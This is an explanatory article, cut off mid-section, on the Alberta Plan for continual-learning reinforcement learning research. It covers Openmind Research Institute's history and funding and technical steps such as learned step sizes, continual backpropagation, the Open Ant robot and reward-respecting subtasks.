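# The Alberta Plan for AI Research and Openmind Research Institute

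## The Alberta Plan and its adoption by Openmind Research Institute

The Alberta Plan is a programme of basic research in artificial intelligence. Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, three professors at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, posted it online in August 2022 and revised it that October. They describe twelve steps toward a computer agent that learns for as long as it runs, relies only on its own interaction with the world, and builds a model of the world that it uses to plan. Openmind Research Institute, a Canadian non-profit that Sutton co-founded in 2023, uses the plan as the starting point for its research.

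Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) describe *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* as "provisional, a draft, a working plan". It covers 5 to 10 years of work and focuses on gaps in researchers' understanding rather than on applications. They expect their basic commitments to stay fairly stable but the steps to change, especially the last ones. Taproot Edmonton's local news report, *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton*, dates the document to March 2023, so they have probably revised it since 2022.

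Their stated goal is a "prototype AI", a complete system that learns, models and plans continually, and they warn that the earliest version may not be impressive. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where all three are fellows, presented the plan more ambitiously, as a route to artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that learns and understands tasks at a near-human level. Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022) also reports that Sutton, in a talk that summer, put the chance of someone building an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of Sutton's 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, goes further, addressing how superintelligence could arise from an agent's experience.

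Steps 1 to 6 of the Alberta Plan rework the standard methods for learning predictions and behaviour without a model of the world. The later steps add planning, then skills that the agent invents for itself, and finally an agent that helps another agent think. The plan is to take each problem in the simplest setting where it comes up and try to solve it fully there. The order of the steps is flexible. A complete system can't be built without its component abilities, but nobody can be sure which abilities it needs before building one, so the plan calls for working on both at once and accepting some wasted effort.

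### The terms of reinforcement learning

The plan belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring more reward over time. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for founding the modern field. The learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a single number.

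For a campus delivery robot, the observation is a camera image and a battery reading, the actions are motor commands, and the reward might be +1 for each parcel it delivers and −1 for each collision. The observation leaves out most of the world, since the robot can't see around corners. The stream of observations, actions and rewards is the agent's experience.

A policy is a rule that takes the agent from its current situation, or state, to an action. A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state. For a policy π and a state s, the quantity it estimates is

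$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s\right]$$

where R is the reward at each later step and the expectation runs over everything that might happen while the agent follows π. The point of having such an estimate is that the agent needn't wait for the outcome. If the robot turns into a corridor, receives no reward, and sees its estimate fall from 5 to 3, it already has grounds to make that turn less likely next time. In an interaction that never ends this sum can grow without limit, so the later steps of the plan use average reward instead: reward per time step over the long run.

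### The four commitments

**Ordinary experience.** Most current AI systems learn from material that people have prepared, such as labelled images or text from the internet. Sutton and colleagues give no priority to such material, human assistance, or access to the environment's inner workings. They grant that human input can improve a system's performance, but object that the benefit typically doesn't grow as computers get faster.

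That objection comes from "The Bitter Lesson", an essay Sutton published in 2019. AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a domain into their systems, but in the long run general methods that improve with more computation, chiefly search and learning, have overtaken those systems. Sutton concludes that researchers should focus on methods that scale with computation.

In a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton rejected the common readings of this as a case against clever algorithms or against prior knowledge as such. He said that fancy algorithms are necessary, provided that they scale. He also sees no conflict in principle between the knowledge an agent starts with and the knowledge it gains, though in practice researchers attached to the first kind have tended to neglect the second.

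**Temporal uniformity** means that the same algorithms run at every time step, with no separate training phase. If the agent learns, plans or constructs new features (the numbers from which it builds its predictions and decisions), it does so on every step. Reward counts equally at every step. By contrast, developers usually train a large language model first and then keep its weights fixed while people use it.

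The Alberta Plan gives a modest reason for uniformity, which is that it leaves the designer fewer choices to make. The plan treats uniformity partly as a discipline that researchers may depart from, so long as they notice when they do. Sutton has a stronger argument, which Amii reported as the Big World Problem. The world is always vastly more complex than any agent in it, so the agent's knowledge is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the world changes. The best an agent can do is fit its knowledge to the part of the world it is in now and refit it as it moves on.

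That is a good argument for learning that never stops. It is less clearly an argument for learning at every step, since an agent that updated itself in a batch each night could also keep up with slow change. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now business partner, came close to conceding this when talking to Sequoia Capital. The company behind the coding tool Cursor updates its completion model from large batches of users' data, and Javed counted that as continual learning. But he complained that it is inefficient, and that one person who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else in the batch.

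**Attention to computation.** Computing power grows exponentially but is always finite. Sutton and colleagues argue that using it efficiently matters more as it grows, because an agent's abilities then depend more on computation. An agent that must react fast needs short time steps, too short to find the best action. A robot, for example, has to brake for a cyclist before it has finished working out the best route. The plan therefore prioritizes quick reactions and lets planning improve them in the meantime. When a decision can wait, the quick reaction may be to delay, as a chess player does until she is sure of her move.

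The environment may contain other agents, including people and learning machines, whose behaviour can change in response to what the agent does. The agent may then need to communicate, cooperate or compete. This doesn't change the formal problem, because other agents affect the learner through the same observations and rewards as the rest of the environment. The Alberta Plan takes a particular interest in intelligence amplification, where one agent uses what it has learned to improve the perception, decisions or actions of another, as a prosthetic limb or a cognitive assistant might. It calls this an important part of reaching AI's full potential, but gives less argument here than for its other commitments.

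### The base agent

The authors design around what they call the base agent. It derives from Sutton's "Common Model of the Intelligent Agent", a 2022 proposal for a picture of decision-making that AI, psychology, control theory, neuroscience and economics could share. The main change is that the base agent may have several policies and value functions. It has four components:

- **Perception** turns the newest observation into an updated state, a summary of the agent's experience so far. A single camera image may not show which floor the robot is on, but the state can carry that information forward.
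- **Reactive policies** map the state to actions. The primary policy aims at reward and picks the action that the agent actually takes. Others may aim at something else, such as staying near a charger.
- **Value functions**, one for each policy, estimate how well things will go. The agent uses them to improve the policies.
- **The transition model** predicts the next state and the next reward from a state and an action. It can also work with an option, which is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, for example "drive to the lift and stop at the door". It then predicts the state at the end of the option and the reward collected along the way.

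Most of this runs in the foreground, meaning on every time step. An observation arrives, perception produces a state, and the primary policy produces an action. The value functions evaluate the new state and, through it, the previous action. Learning processes then adjust all four components using the latest events. These processes rely on eligibility traces, which are short-lived records of which recent states and actions deserve credit or blame for what has just happened.

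Planning runs in the background, when it won't delay the agent's other processes. The agent starts from some state, imagines taking an action or option, predicts the result with the transition model, and evaluates it with a value function. It then adjusts its policies and value functions as if the imagined events had happened. Suppose the robot usually turns left at a junction and has learned that the left corridor is now closed. A few rounds of planning can change that habit before it next reaches the junction. Planning rarely finishes within one time step and doesn't have to. The Alberta Plan compares the division between planning and the agent's other processes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's slow and fast systems of thought.

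Much of this design still consists of unsolved problems. The Alberta Plan describes perception as perhaps the least understood part. Engineers can specify it by hand, as when a program for Atari video games keeps the last four frames, but how an agent should learn it is an open question. Planning is well understood in simple cases but unclear when the agent has to combine approximation, randomness and options. The base agent also has no subtasks and no method for deciding which states to plan from. Only the learning of value functions and policies is fairly well understood, and the plan still calls for better methods for continual learning in non-linear networks.

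### From DeepMind to Openmind

When the three authors wrote the plan, they also worked for DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, in an Edmonton office they had founded in 2017. Google's parent company, Alphabet, closed the office in January 2023 while cutting 12,000 jobs. The office had 27 researchers, according to *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google’s DeepMind* (Snyder, 2023). DeepMind offered to keep them on if they moved to another office. Sutton stayed in Edmonton. He told Snyder that at DeepMind "we weren't entirely our own masters" and that the closure freed them to concentrate on the Alberta Plan.

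Sutton announced the new institute on May 26, 2023, in the closing keynote of Amii's Upper Bound conference. Taproot Edmonton reported that he described a donor-funded network of researchers who would share their results openly. It would pursue "Agent AI", systems that learn and adapt from experience, as opposed to "Tool AI" such as ChatGPT, which in Sutton's view has power only when a person uses it. In June the team was Sutton, research scientist Joseph Modayil, and Melanie Marvin, who ran operations. Golob (2023), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research*, noted that Modayil and Marvin had also worked at the Edmonton office, and gave October as the launch date. But Openmind started in late November, with a weekend retreat in Banff. Its first board members were Sutton, Modayil, and Randy Goebel, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta.

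Huawei Canada, a subsidiary of the Chinese telecommunications company, provided $4.8 million, which drew immediate criticism. Since 2021 the federal government had restricted research partnerships between public universities and entities with ties to countries it considers security risks, and Alberta had similar rules. Neither stopped Huawei from funding researchers outside a university. China Watch Canada's *Prominent AI researcher launches new Alberta lab with funding from Huawei* (2023), a repost of a Globe and Mail story, reports the objections. Margaret McCuaig-Johnston of the University of Ottawa saw the funding as a way around the federal rules. Jim Hinton, a patent lawyer, argued that a funder has soft power even when it sets few formal conditions, and that a multinational is better placed than Canadian firms to profit from open research.

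Sutton replied that Huawei had asked for no control and no intellectual property, and that Openmind would refuse further money if the company tried to influence the research. His co-authors, Bowling and Pilarski, were to help select the researchers. Sutton told The Globe and Mail that he hoped the arrangement would be "an example of how things could be really good", as quoted in The Peak's *Huawei backs new Canadian AI lab*. These terms partly address the worry about control, but they don't address Hinton's point about who benefits, because open publication most helps those with the means to use it. Openmind also wrote in its briefing note that its researchers would likely go on to work with its donors.

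Openmind Research Institute promises on its website to share all its results, for example as papers and open-source code, and to place no intellectual property restrictions on them. It calls the Alberta Plan a starting point and expects to depart from it as new evidence and difficulties emerge. Its research questions are close to those of the plan: how minds can form from a continuing stream of data, how they can learn in real time and change their own internal structure, and how they can reason where humans have no prior knowledge. In March 2026 the site listed Modayil as founder, president and research director, and Sutton and Goebel as founders. It also listed four research fellows: Kris De Asis, Arsalan Sharifnassab, John Martin and Sorina Lupu.

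In an interview with the podcast TalkRL at a 2025 reinforcement learning conference in Edmonton, Modayil described the plan as a deliberate, deeper look at the basic problems blocking better algorithms. He leaves large language models out of his account of intelligence because, in his view, they don't explain a squirrel's intelligence or what drives a mind to explore and pursue goals. He accepted that a robot, like a young animal, may start life with a lot built in, but he wants to understand how complexity emerges from the stream of experience, "learning while you're doing". His timeline was much looser than the plan's. He said the work could take one decade or five, though he would be surprised not to see substantial progress within ten years.

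### Keen Technologies and Oak Lab

Sutton has pursued the same ideas at companies as well as at Openmind. In 2023 he joined Keen Technologies, which the video-game programmer John Carmack had founded the year before. The Logic's *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive's startup to combat industry groupthink* reported that Keen had five employees.

On July 13, 2026, Sutton announced that he and Javed were leaving Keen to start a company, Oak Lab. It shares its name with the architecture in Step 11 of the plan, in which an agent keeps testing and replacing its own skills. Sutton's stated reason was that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need a thorough reworking (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He and Javed told Sequoia Capital that they want an agent whose knowledge ranges from muscle movements to booking a flight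 and stays coherent without human correction. They plan to hire only a few people at first, and Javed expects results in the new direction to get worse before they get better.

Their long-range target is an agent with a trillion adjustable weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed called this impossible with present technology, since holding that many weights in memory would probably use more than 20 watts. Sutton argued that if computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve roughly a hundredfold in ten years, so 20 watts in 2036 corresponds to 2,000 watts now. This calculation only restates the target in present-day terms. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already use less than 2,000 watts, but the pair offered no demonstration.

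It is unclear whether the new company has changed Sutton's role at Openmind. He sat on the first board in 2023. In March 2026, the institute's site listed him only as founder and listed two newer names, Allen Lau and Omar Rana, as board members. He may have left the board by then, or the site may not have repeated the board title for founders. Amii's profile page, *Richard S. Sutton*, still listed him as Openmind's founder in April 2026, alongside his post at Keen. Neither he nor Javed mentioned Openmind when they described Oak Lab to Sequoia Capital that summer.

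## Steps 1 to 7: continual learning and control

Step 1 of the Alberta Plan studies how to keep learning for a long time and get better at learning along the way. Following the strategy of starting from the simplest setting, it leaves out the agent, so there are no actions or rewards, and no features to invent. A learner receives a list of numbers (the features), predicts another number, and then finds out the correct answer. The best way to predict drifts over time, which is the only complication. Later steps add back the features to invent, the actions, and the rewards.

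### Step 1: learning the step sizes

The learner multiplies each feature by a weight, a number that it adjusts as it learns, and adds up the results. Sutton and colleagues consider update rules of the form

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,(y^* - y)\,\tilde{x}_i$$

where y is the prediction, y* is the correct answer, and α_i is the step size for weight i. The last term is the normalized input, (x_i − μ_i)/σ_i, in which μ_i and σ_i are running estimates of the feature's mean and standard deviation. Without normalization, the choice of units affects how fast each weight learns. Recording a distance in millimetres instead of metres makes the input 1,000 times larger, so the weight changes 1,000 times as much and the effect on the prediction is a million times as large. Normalization is common, but in 2022 the three authors wrote that nobody had definitively established its effect when the estimates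 have to track a changing stream.

An expert usually picks one step size for the whole system, but Step 1 calls for an algorithm that sets a separate one for each weight. Suppose the error y* − y is 0.5, two inputs both equal 1, and their step sizes are 0.4 and 0.01. The first weight changes by 0.2 and the second by 0.005. The algorithm thus attributes nearly all of the error to the first feature and leaves what was already learned about the second almost unchanged.

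Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, introduced an algorithm that learns these step sizes, called IDBD (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta). For each weight it keeps h_i, a fading record of recent changes to that weight. On every example it computes

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = e^{\beta_i}$$

where δ is the error and θ sets how fast the step sizes themselves change. If the latest correction points the same way as the recent ones, the weight has been moving too slowly and its step size grows. If the corrections keep reversing, the weight has been overshooting and its step size shrinks. In the example above, h_i for the first weight is 0.2 after the update, assuming it started at zero. With θ at 0.1 and the input still at 1, a next error of 0.3 would raise the step size from 0.4 to about 0.402, and an error of −0.3 would lower it to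 about 0.398. Over thousands of examples these nudges add up.

In *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024), Degris, Javed and colleagues tested IDBD on a problem with 20 inputs. Fifteen were irrelevant, with a correct weight of zero. The other five had correct weights of +1 or −1, and one of those weights flipped sign every 20 examples. IDBD learned small step sizes for the irrelevant inputs and kept large ones for the rest, and it did as well as a learner set from the start to ignore the irrelevant inputs. RMSProp and Adam, two standard optimizers in deep learning, did slightly worse than a single fixed step size. They divide each weight's update by the typical size of its recent updates. Because all the inputs in this problem had the same spread and shared the same error, every weight ended up with the same step size.

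Another of their tests used a single target that drifts under noise. When the target drifts faster, the learner should take larger steps. But faster drift also causes larger errors, which make RMSProp take smaller steps. IDBD tracked the best step size closely.

This is why learned step sizes can rank features by relevance. For an irrelevant feature, the error is noise, so the corrections keep changing direction and the step size shrinks. A feature that bears on a changing answer gets consistent corrections. But IDBD measures how much a weight still needs to move, so an important feature with a large, constant weight could still end up with a small step size. That can't happen in the 20-input test, because the only stable weights there are zero.

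The plan calls for step sizes that don't need manual tuning. IDBD only partly achieves this, because someone still has to choose θ. When Degris and colleagues varied the size of the correct weights between 0.1 and 10, the best θ changed by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for ordinary learning didn't change. IDBD also assumes a linear learner. *MetaOptimize* (2024), which Openmind fellow Arsalan Sharifnassab co-wrote, presents a more general framework for learning step sizes and other settings, with IDBD as a special case.

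### Step 2: finding new features

In Step 2 the learner has to make new features by combining existing ones, because adjusting step sizes can identify useless features but can't create better ones. It has room for a limited number of features, so it must decide which to discard, when to do so, and how to build replacements. Sutton and colleagues expect the solution to be some form of smart generation followed by smart testing. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this step is "almost the most important", because an agent that can keep learning in a deep network can also keep its model of the world up to date.

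Deep networks already find features. Each unit in a network computes one from the layer below, and backpropagation, the standard training method, adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that networks lose this ability as they keep learning new tasks. They trained networks to tell apart two kinds of object at a time, drawn from 1,000 kinds in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. The tasks didn't get harder, so a fall in accuracy had to come from the network. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden features, and some did worse.

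Performance also declined with continued training in other experiments. On CIFAR-100, another image collection, the researchers added classes five at a time and compared the network with one retrained from scratch at each stage. Earlier training helped at first but reduced accuracy after 40 classes, and at 100 classes the continually trained network was 5% less accurate. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO performed well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing every episode.

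Many units in the networks had gone dormant, and others had become nearly identical. A network starts with small random weights that give it a variety of possible features to develop, but training uses up this variety without replacing it.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing it. The algorithm tracks a utility for each unit,

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|o_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

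where o_i is the unit's output and the w_ik are its outgoing weights. A unit that is mostly silent, or that later units mostly ignore, has low utility. Every so often the algorithm gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the newcomer doesn't disturb what the network already does. The newcomer then has zero utility and would be next in line for replacement, so the algorithm protects it for a while (1,000 updates on CIFAR-100). Replacement is slow. At the rate used on CIFAR-100, a layer of 512 units lost one about every 200 updates.

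Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and performed best of all the methods on ImageNet. With the ant, it left little or no loss of plasticity, but only when combined with L2 regularization, a slight penalty on large weights. Without that penalty, the results depended too heavily on the settings.

Dohare and colleagues concluded that gradient descent isn't enough and that sustained deep learning needs a random component. Their own results are less clear-cut, because L2 regularization, which has no random component, by itself kept the ImageNet network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Continual backpropagation also only partly addresses Step 2, because it tests features but hardly designs them. New units are random, not built from features that have proved useful, and the utility measures what a unit contributes now, not what it might contribute later.

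By 2026, continual backpropagation was one of many remedies for lost plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) lists methods that partly reset the whole network, penalties that keep weights near their starting values, techniques that preserve the variety of the features, and methods that reset single units, as continual backpropagation does. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that on simulated robot tasks, continual backpropagation generally did no better than TD3, the reinforcement learning algorithm it was meant to improve. The researchers inferred that the bottleneck in those tasks was stability, meaning keeping what the network has learned. The result covers only one base algorithm and one family of tasks, but it suggests that lost plasticity isn't what limits every agent that learns for a long time.

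The utility formula doesn't suit every network either. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning in Robotics* (2026) uses units whose output runs from −1 to 1. A unit stuck at either end can barely learn, but the original formula would rate it highly for its large output. The researchers therefore changed the formula to favour units whose output can still change. They also describe layer normalization, which rescales the signals within a layer, as effective against loss of plasticity, whereas Dohare and colleagues had found that normalization made the problem worse. The two findings probably concern different kinds of normalization, and it seems unsettled whether normalization helps.

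Sutton has since made a larger claim, telling Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys old knowledge, is "totally curable" by combining a learned step size for every weight with the generating and testing of units. With tiny step sizes, most of the network would barely change in response to any one example. Javed added that existing models couldn't just adopt the method, because a network has to learn its step sizes and its knowledge together from scratch. The idea is plausible, but the 2024 experiments don't establish it. They measured how well networks learn new things, and on CIFAR-100 the researchers kept training on the old classes so that forgetting wouldn't affect the results. Sutton described combining the two ideas well as work for the next couple of years.

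### Steps 3 to 5 and 7: prediction, control and average reward

In Steps 1 and 2 each example is independent of the one before. Step 3 repeats both steps on a continuous stream, where what happens now depends on what happened earlier. The learner's task there is to learn general value functions (GVFs), which predict the future total of any chosen signal C:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[C_{t+1} + \gamma C_{t+2} + \gamma^2 C_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s\right]$$

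The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes events further in the future count for less. If C is the reward, the GVF is an ordinary discounted value function. But C could also be the charge that a delivery robot draws from its battery, or a count of its collisions. A GVF's prediction can also end at an event. For example, the robot can predict how much charge it will use before it reaches the lift.

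To learn on every step, the agent compares its estimate with the signal it has just received plus its estimate for the next state:

$$\delta = C_{t+1} + \gamma\,v(S_{t+1}) - v(S_t)$$

This temporal-difference error replaces the error y* − y from Step 1, so the methods for learning step sizes can still apply. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) extends IDBD to temporal-difference learning. The extended algorithm separated relevant features from irrelevant ones, including on a prediction task with a real robot.

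Features must now also carry information about the past. If a bell rings two seconds before food arrives, nothing in the agent's observation just before the food predicts it. The plan therefore suggests tests modelled on classical conditioning, and features that include older signals and fading traces of them. It also calls for off-policy learning, in which the agent learns about one way of behaving while it follows another.

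**Step 4** adds actions through an actor-critic design, in which the actor is a policy and the critic is a value function. After each action, the critic computes the temporal-difference error, and a positive error makes the actor more likely to choose that action again in that state. The plan begins with bandit problems, where each choice brings an immediate reward and has no later consequences, and works up to long sequences with feature finding. The main difficulty is that the actor and critic depend on each other, so when the actor changes its behaviour, the critic's estimates still describe the old policy.

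Learning from one moment at a time is notoriously unstable in deep networks, because a single odd example can trigger a huge update. The usual fix is to store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random batches of it, which averages out the oddities but departs from the plan's preference for processing events as they occur. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, avoid storage by choosing the result of an update first and then solving for the step size. For a value function the step size is

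$$\alpha_t = \frac{\eta}{\lVert \nabla v(S_t) \rVert^2}$$

where η is the fraction of the error to remove, and the denominator measures how sensitive the estimate is to the weights. If the estimate is 3, the target is 5 and η is 0.1, the estimate moves to about 3.2 however steep the network happens to be at that point. For the actor, the algorithm limits how much the probability of the chosen action typically changes.

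The team, which includes Sutton and the Openmind fellow Kris De Asis, reports the best results so far for learning without storage, often on a par with methods that use a replay buffer. They note that because the step size depends on the action the agent took, it can favour some actions over others and bias the direction in which the policy learns, though this didn't hinder learning in their experiments. The method steadies the updates, but to determine which weights should change it uses RMSProp's scaling, which failed to distinguish stable weights from changing ones in tests by Degris and colleagues.

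**Step 5** replaces total reward with average reward. Suppose one routine earns the robot a reward of 10 every 5 steps and another earns 6 every 2 steps. The second is better because it averages 3 per step, while the first averages 2 despite its larger reward. The agent still needs to know which states are good within a routine, so it learns the average, subtracts it from each reward, and adds up what remains. In the second routine, a state one step from the reward has a value 3 higher than a state two steps from it.

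Alternatively, the agent can learn the total reward of a longer piece of behaviour and how long it lasts. This is convenient for planning with average reward, the subject of **Step 7**. Suppose the robot now averages a reward of 3 per step and considers a 5-step detour that would earn 10 in total and return it to where it started. It would normally earn 15 in 5 steps, so the detour would leave it 5 worse off. The proposed method, asynchronous dynamic programming, uses the transition model to update the value of one state at a time, in any order, so the agent can do a little planning at each moment. Step 7 starts with problems small enough to store every state's value in a table, then moves on to learned features.

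### Step 6: the Open Ant

Average-reward methods need problems that never end, but most standard test problems are divided into episodes. Step 6 includes collecting continuing problems and converting episodic ones. In July 2026 Openmind researchers went further by moving one such problem from simulation to a physical robot. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents the 1.2-kilogram robot, which is based on the simulated ant that researchers have used for years. It has eight motors and 3D-printed legs, costs about $2,200 in parts, and runs from a wall socket.

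The robot's task is to walk back and forth. An overhead camera measures how far it has moved in the current target direction, and that distance is the reward. When the robot leaves a circle 30 centimetres in radius, the target direction changes to point back towards the centre. Nobody has to carry the robot back to a starting point, so in principle it can keep learning forever.

The team ran five 80-minute trials of each of two very different algorithms, starting from no knowledge of walking. SARSA(λ) is a simple method that learns a value for each action in each situation, here with a linear learner on fixed features. In every trial it learned a slow but competent walk within about an hour, moving at 2 to 4 centimetres per second while choosing about a quarter of its actions at random. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a deep-learning method that uses a replay buffer, also learned a stable walk in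 all five trials and in five more on a cheaper version of the robot, though people had to untangle the robot from its cables more often.

These results show that an hour of real experience can be enough to learn to walk, but the team gave the algorithms a lot of help that the plan aims to do without. Both algorithms maximized discounted reward, although the team scored the robot by its average reward. For SARSA(λ), they chose discounting for simplicity. SARSA(λ) also picked from eight half-second movements instead of controlling the joints directly, and the researchers had designed those movements after observing how animals and other robots walk. They had tuned its settings in simulation, trying 100 combinations ten times each. *Position* (2026), a paper on continual learning in deployed systems, argues that tuning should happen during deployment and not in "a hidden offline phase". Lupu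 and colleagues report their tuning openly, but the hour on the robot doesn't include the thousand simulated runs.

Discounting is probably the least serious of these departures, since reward arrives steadily as the robot walks. The ready-made movements matter more, because they supply part of the skill the robot is supposed to discover. SAC controlled the joints directly without them, within limits the team set.

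The team also trained SAC policies in simulation and moved about ten of them to the robot without further learning. All walked in the right direction, so the simulator was accurate in the essentials. But their ranking changed, and the best policy in simulation came sixth on the robot. Each policy ran for only ten minutes on the robot, which got caught in the cables during some runs, so some of the change in ranking may be due to chance.

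Newcomers could use the robot too. At Openmind's winter school in Malaysia, five teams totalling 20 people with little background in robotics or reinforcement learning had three days with it. All five teams got both learning and transfer from simulation to the robot working. Their task, walking forward, was episodic, so the school did not test how well the platform suits continual learning.

The physical robot did face the kind of change that the plan is meant to address. It wore holes in its feet, and dust from the wooden floor altered the friction, much as Dohare and colleagues had altered it by hand in simulation. But 80 minutes is short for a test of lifelong learning. In longer runs, SAC's performance collapsed after about 40 hours in one simulation and later recovered, and SARSA(λ) had a similar collapse on the real robot. Lupu and colleagues don't know the cause. Loss of plasticity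 might explain SAC's collapse but is unlikely to explain SARSA(λ)'s, because a linear learner on fixed features has no hidden units to go dormant.

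## Steps 8 to 12: planning with self-made skills

Step 8 calls for the plan's first complete agent, Prototype-AI I. It combines the continual learning of the earlier steps with a learned transition model, and it plans to maximize average reward. It builds on Dyna, Sutton's architecture from the early 1990s, in which an agent learns from both real events and events simulated with its model. Dyna worked best on problems small enough for a table of states, whereas Prototype-AI I has to learn and plan using features that it finds and revises as it goes.

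The Step 8 agent's model predicts only one time step ahead, and Sutton and colleagues expect the agent to be "weak and limited in many ways" for that reason. For example, a delivery robot that makes ten decisions a second would have to chain 3,000 predictions to plan a five-minute trip. If each prediction had a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole chain would be right only about 5% of the time.

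The agent also ranks its features to determine which ones the model predicts. A feature rises in the ranking if it helps the model or the planner. This is circular, since a feature that the model leaves out has little chance to be useful in planning. Sutton and colleagues warn that this problem may have no fully satisfactory solution until the agent has options, and they say the same of the one-step model and of choosing what to plan about.

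### Step 9: choosing what to plan about

The order in which planning updates states greatly affects how many updates it needs. In a corridor of 100 states with a newly discovered reward at the far end, an update can raise a state's value only if the next state's value has already risen. An agent that works backwards from the reward needs 100 updates to reach the near end. An agent that picks states at random needs about 10,000, because each pick has a one-in-100 chance of hitting the only state whose value would change.

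Choosing the order of updates is called search control. The best-known method, prioritised sweeping, dates from 1993. The agent keeps a queue of states, ordered by how much an update would change their values. It updates the state at the front, uses the model to find which states lead there, and moves those forward in proportion to the change. In the corridor, this produces the backward sweep automatically.

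A queue like this requires a list of states, which an agent in a large world doesn't have. Learned features add another difficulty, because one update changes the value of every state that shares a feature with the updated one. Sutton, Bowling and two colleagues extended prioritised sweeping to linear learners in 2008, and others have tried to account for unreliable parts of the model, but there is no general method. Step 9 is titled "Search control and exploration", but the plan doesn't explain how the agent should explore.

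### Step 10: turning a feature into a skill

In Step 10 the agent starts to make its own options. It takes its highest-ranked features and puts each through the STOMP progression (SubTask, Option, Model, Planning). *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) develops this progression in detail.

Take a feature x_i that is 1 when the robot is at the lift and 0 elsewhere. The robot's value estimate is a weighted sum of its features, so the weight w_i is what being at the lift currently adds. On a day when many parcels are going upstairs, w_i is high, and on other days it is low. The subtask is to find a way of behaving, and a time K to stop, that maximize

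$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_K + z_i(S_K)\right], \qquad z_i(s) = \hat{v}(s) + (\bar{w}_i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

where v̂(s) is the ordinary value estimate and w̄_i is one of the highest values that w_i takes over time. (The paper also discounts later rewards, which this version leaves out.) The robot collects its normal reward along the way. When it stops, it receives the value of the state it has reached, plus a bonus if the feature is high there. The subtask is called reward-respecting because it keeps the original reward.

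Suppose the lift state currently has a value of 3, w_i is 2 and w̄_i is 10. The stopping value is then 3 + (10 − 2) = 11. The robot can take a short route through a crowded hall, where collisions will reduce its reward by 4, or a longer detour with no penalty. The short route yields 11 − 4 = 7 and the detour yields 11, so the subtask favours the detour. A shortest-path subtask, which subtracts 1 for every step and leaves out the real reward, would favour the short route.

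Without the bonus, the subtask would nearly duplicate the main task, and solving it would teach the robot nothing new. The bonus makes the robot practise reaching the lift on quiet days so that it has the skill on busy ones. This also means only features whose weights vary are worth a subtask. If being at the lift always added the same amount, the robot could learn that once and never need to plan around it again.

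Solving the subtask produces an option, which stops wherever stopping is worth at least as much as continuing. The robot can learn many options at once while doing something else, because the learning is off-policy. If an option would have chosen the robot's latest action with probability 0.5 and the robot chose it with probability 0.25, that step counts double when the robot learns the option.

The robot then learns a model of the option, and planning treats options and single actions alike:

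$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{o}\left[r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\,V(s')\right]$$

Here r(s, o) is the predicted reward from starting option o in state s, and p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that the option stops in s′. With discounting, p also shrinks the longer the option takes. Suppose a busy day raises w_i to 10, so the lift is now worth 11. The detour option has a predicted reward of 0, so a single update raises the value of its starting point to 11. With one-step models, a 20-step detour would need 20 updates in the right order.

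When there are too many states for a table, the model predicts the average features at the end of the option, so a door that is open half the time is predicted as half open. Planning loses nothing from this averaging if the value estimate is a weighted sum of features, because the value of the average features then equals the average of the values.

The update is also why respecting reward matters. An option helps planning only if it gives the maximum in at least one state, which is more likely if it collects a lot of reward and ends in a valuable state.

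### Tests in two and four rooms

Sutton, Machado and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. The simplest had 72 cells in two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal in the far room earned a reward of +1, and each step in a patch between the start and the hallway gave a reward of -1. The agent wandered at random for 50,000 steps to learn its models. The researchers then compared planning with single actions alone, with single actions plus a reward-respecting option for reaching the hallway, and with single actions plus a shortest-path option for reaching the same hallway.

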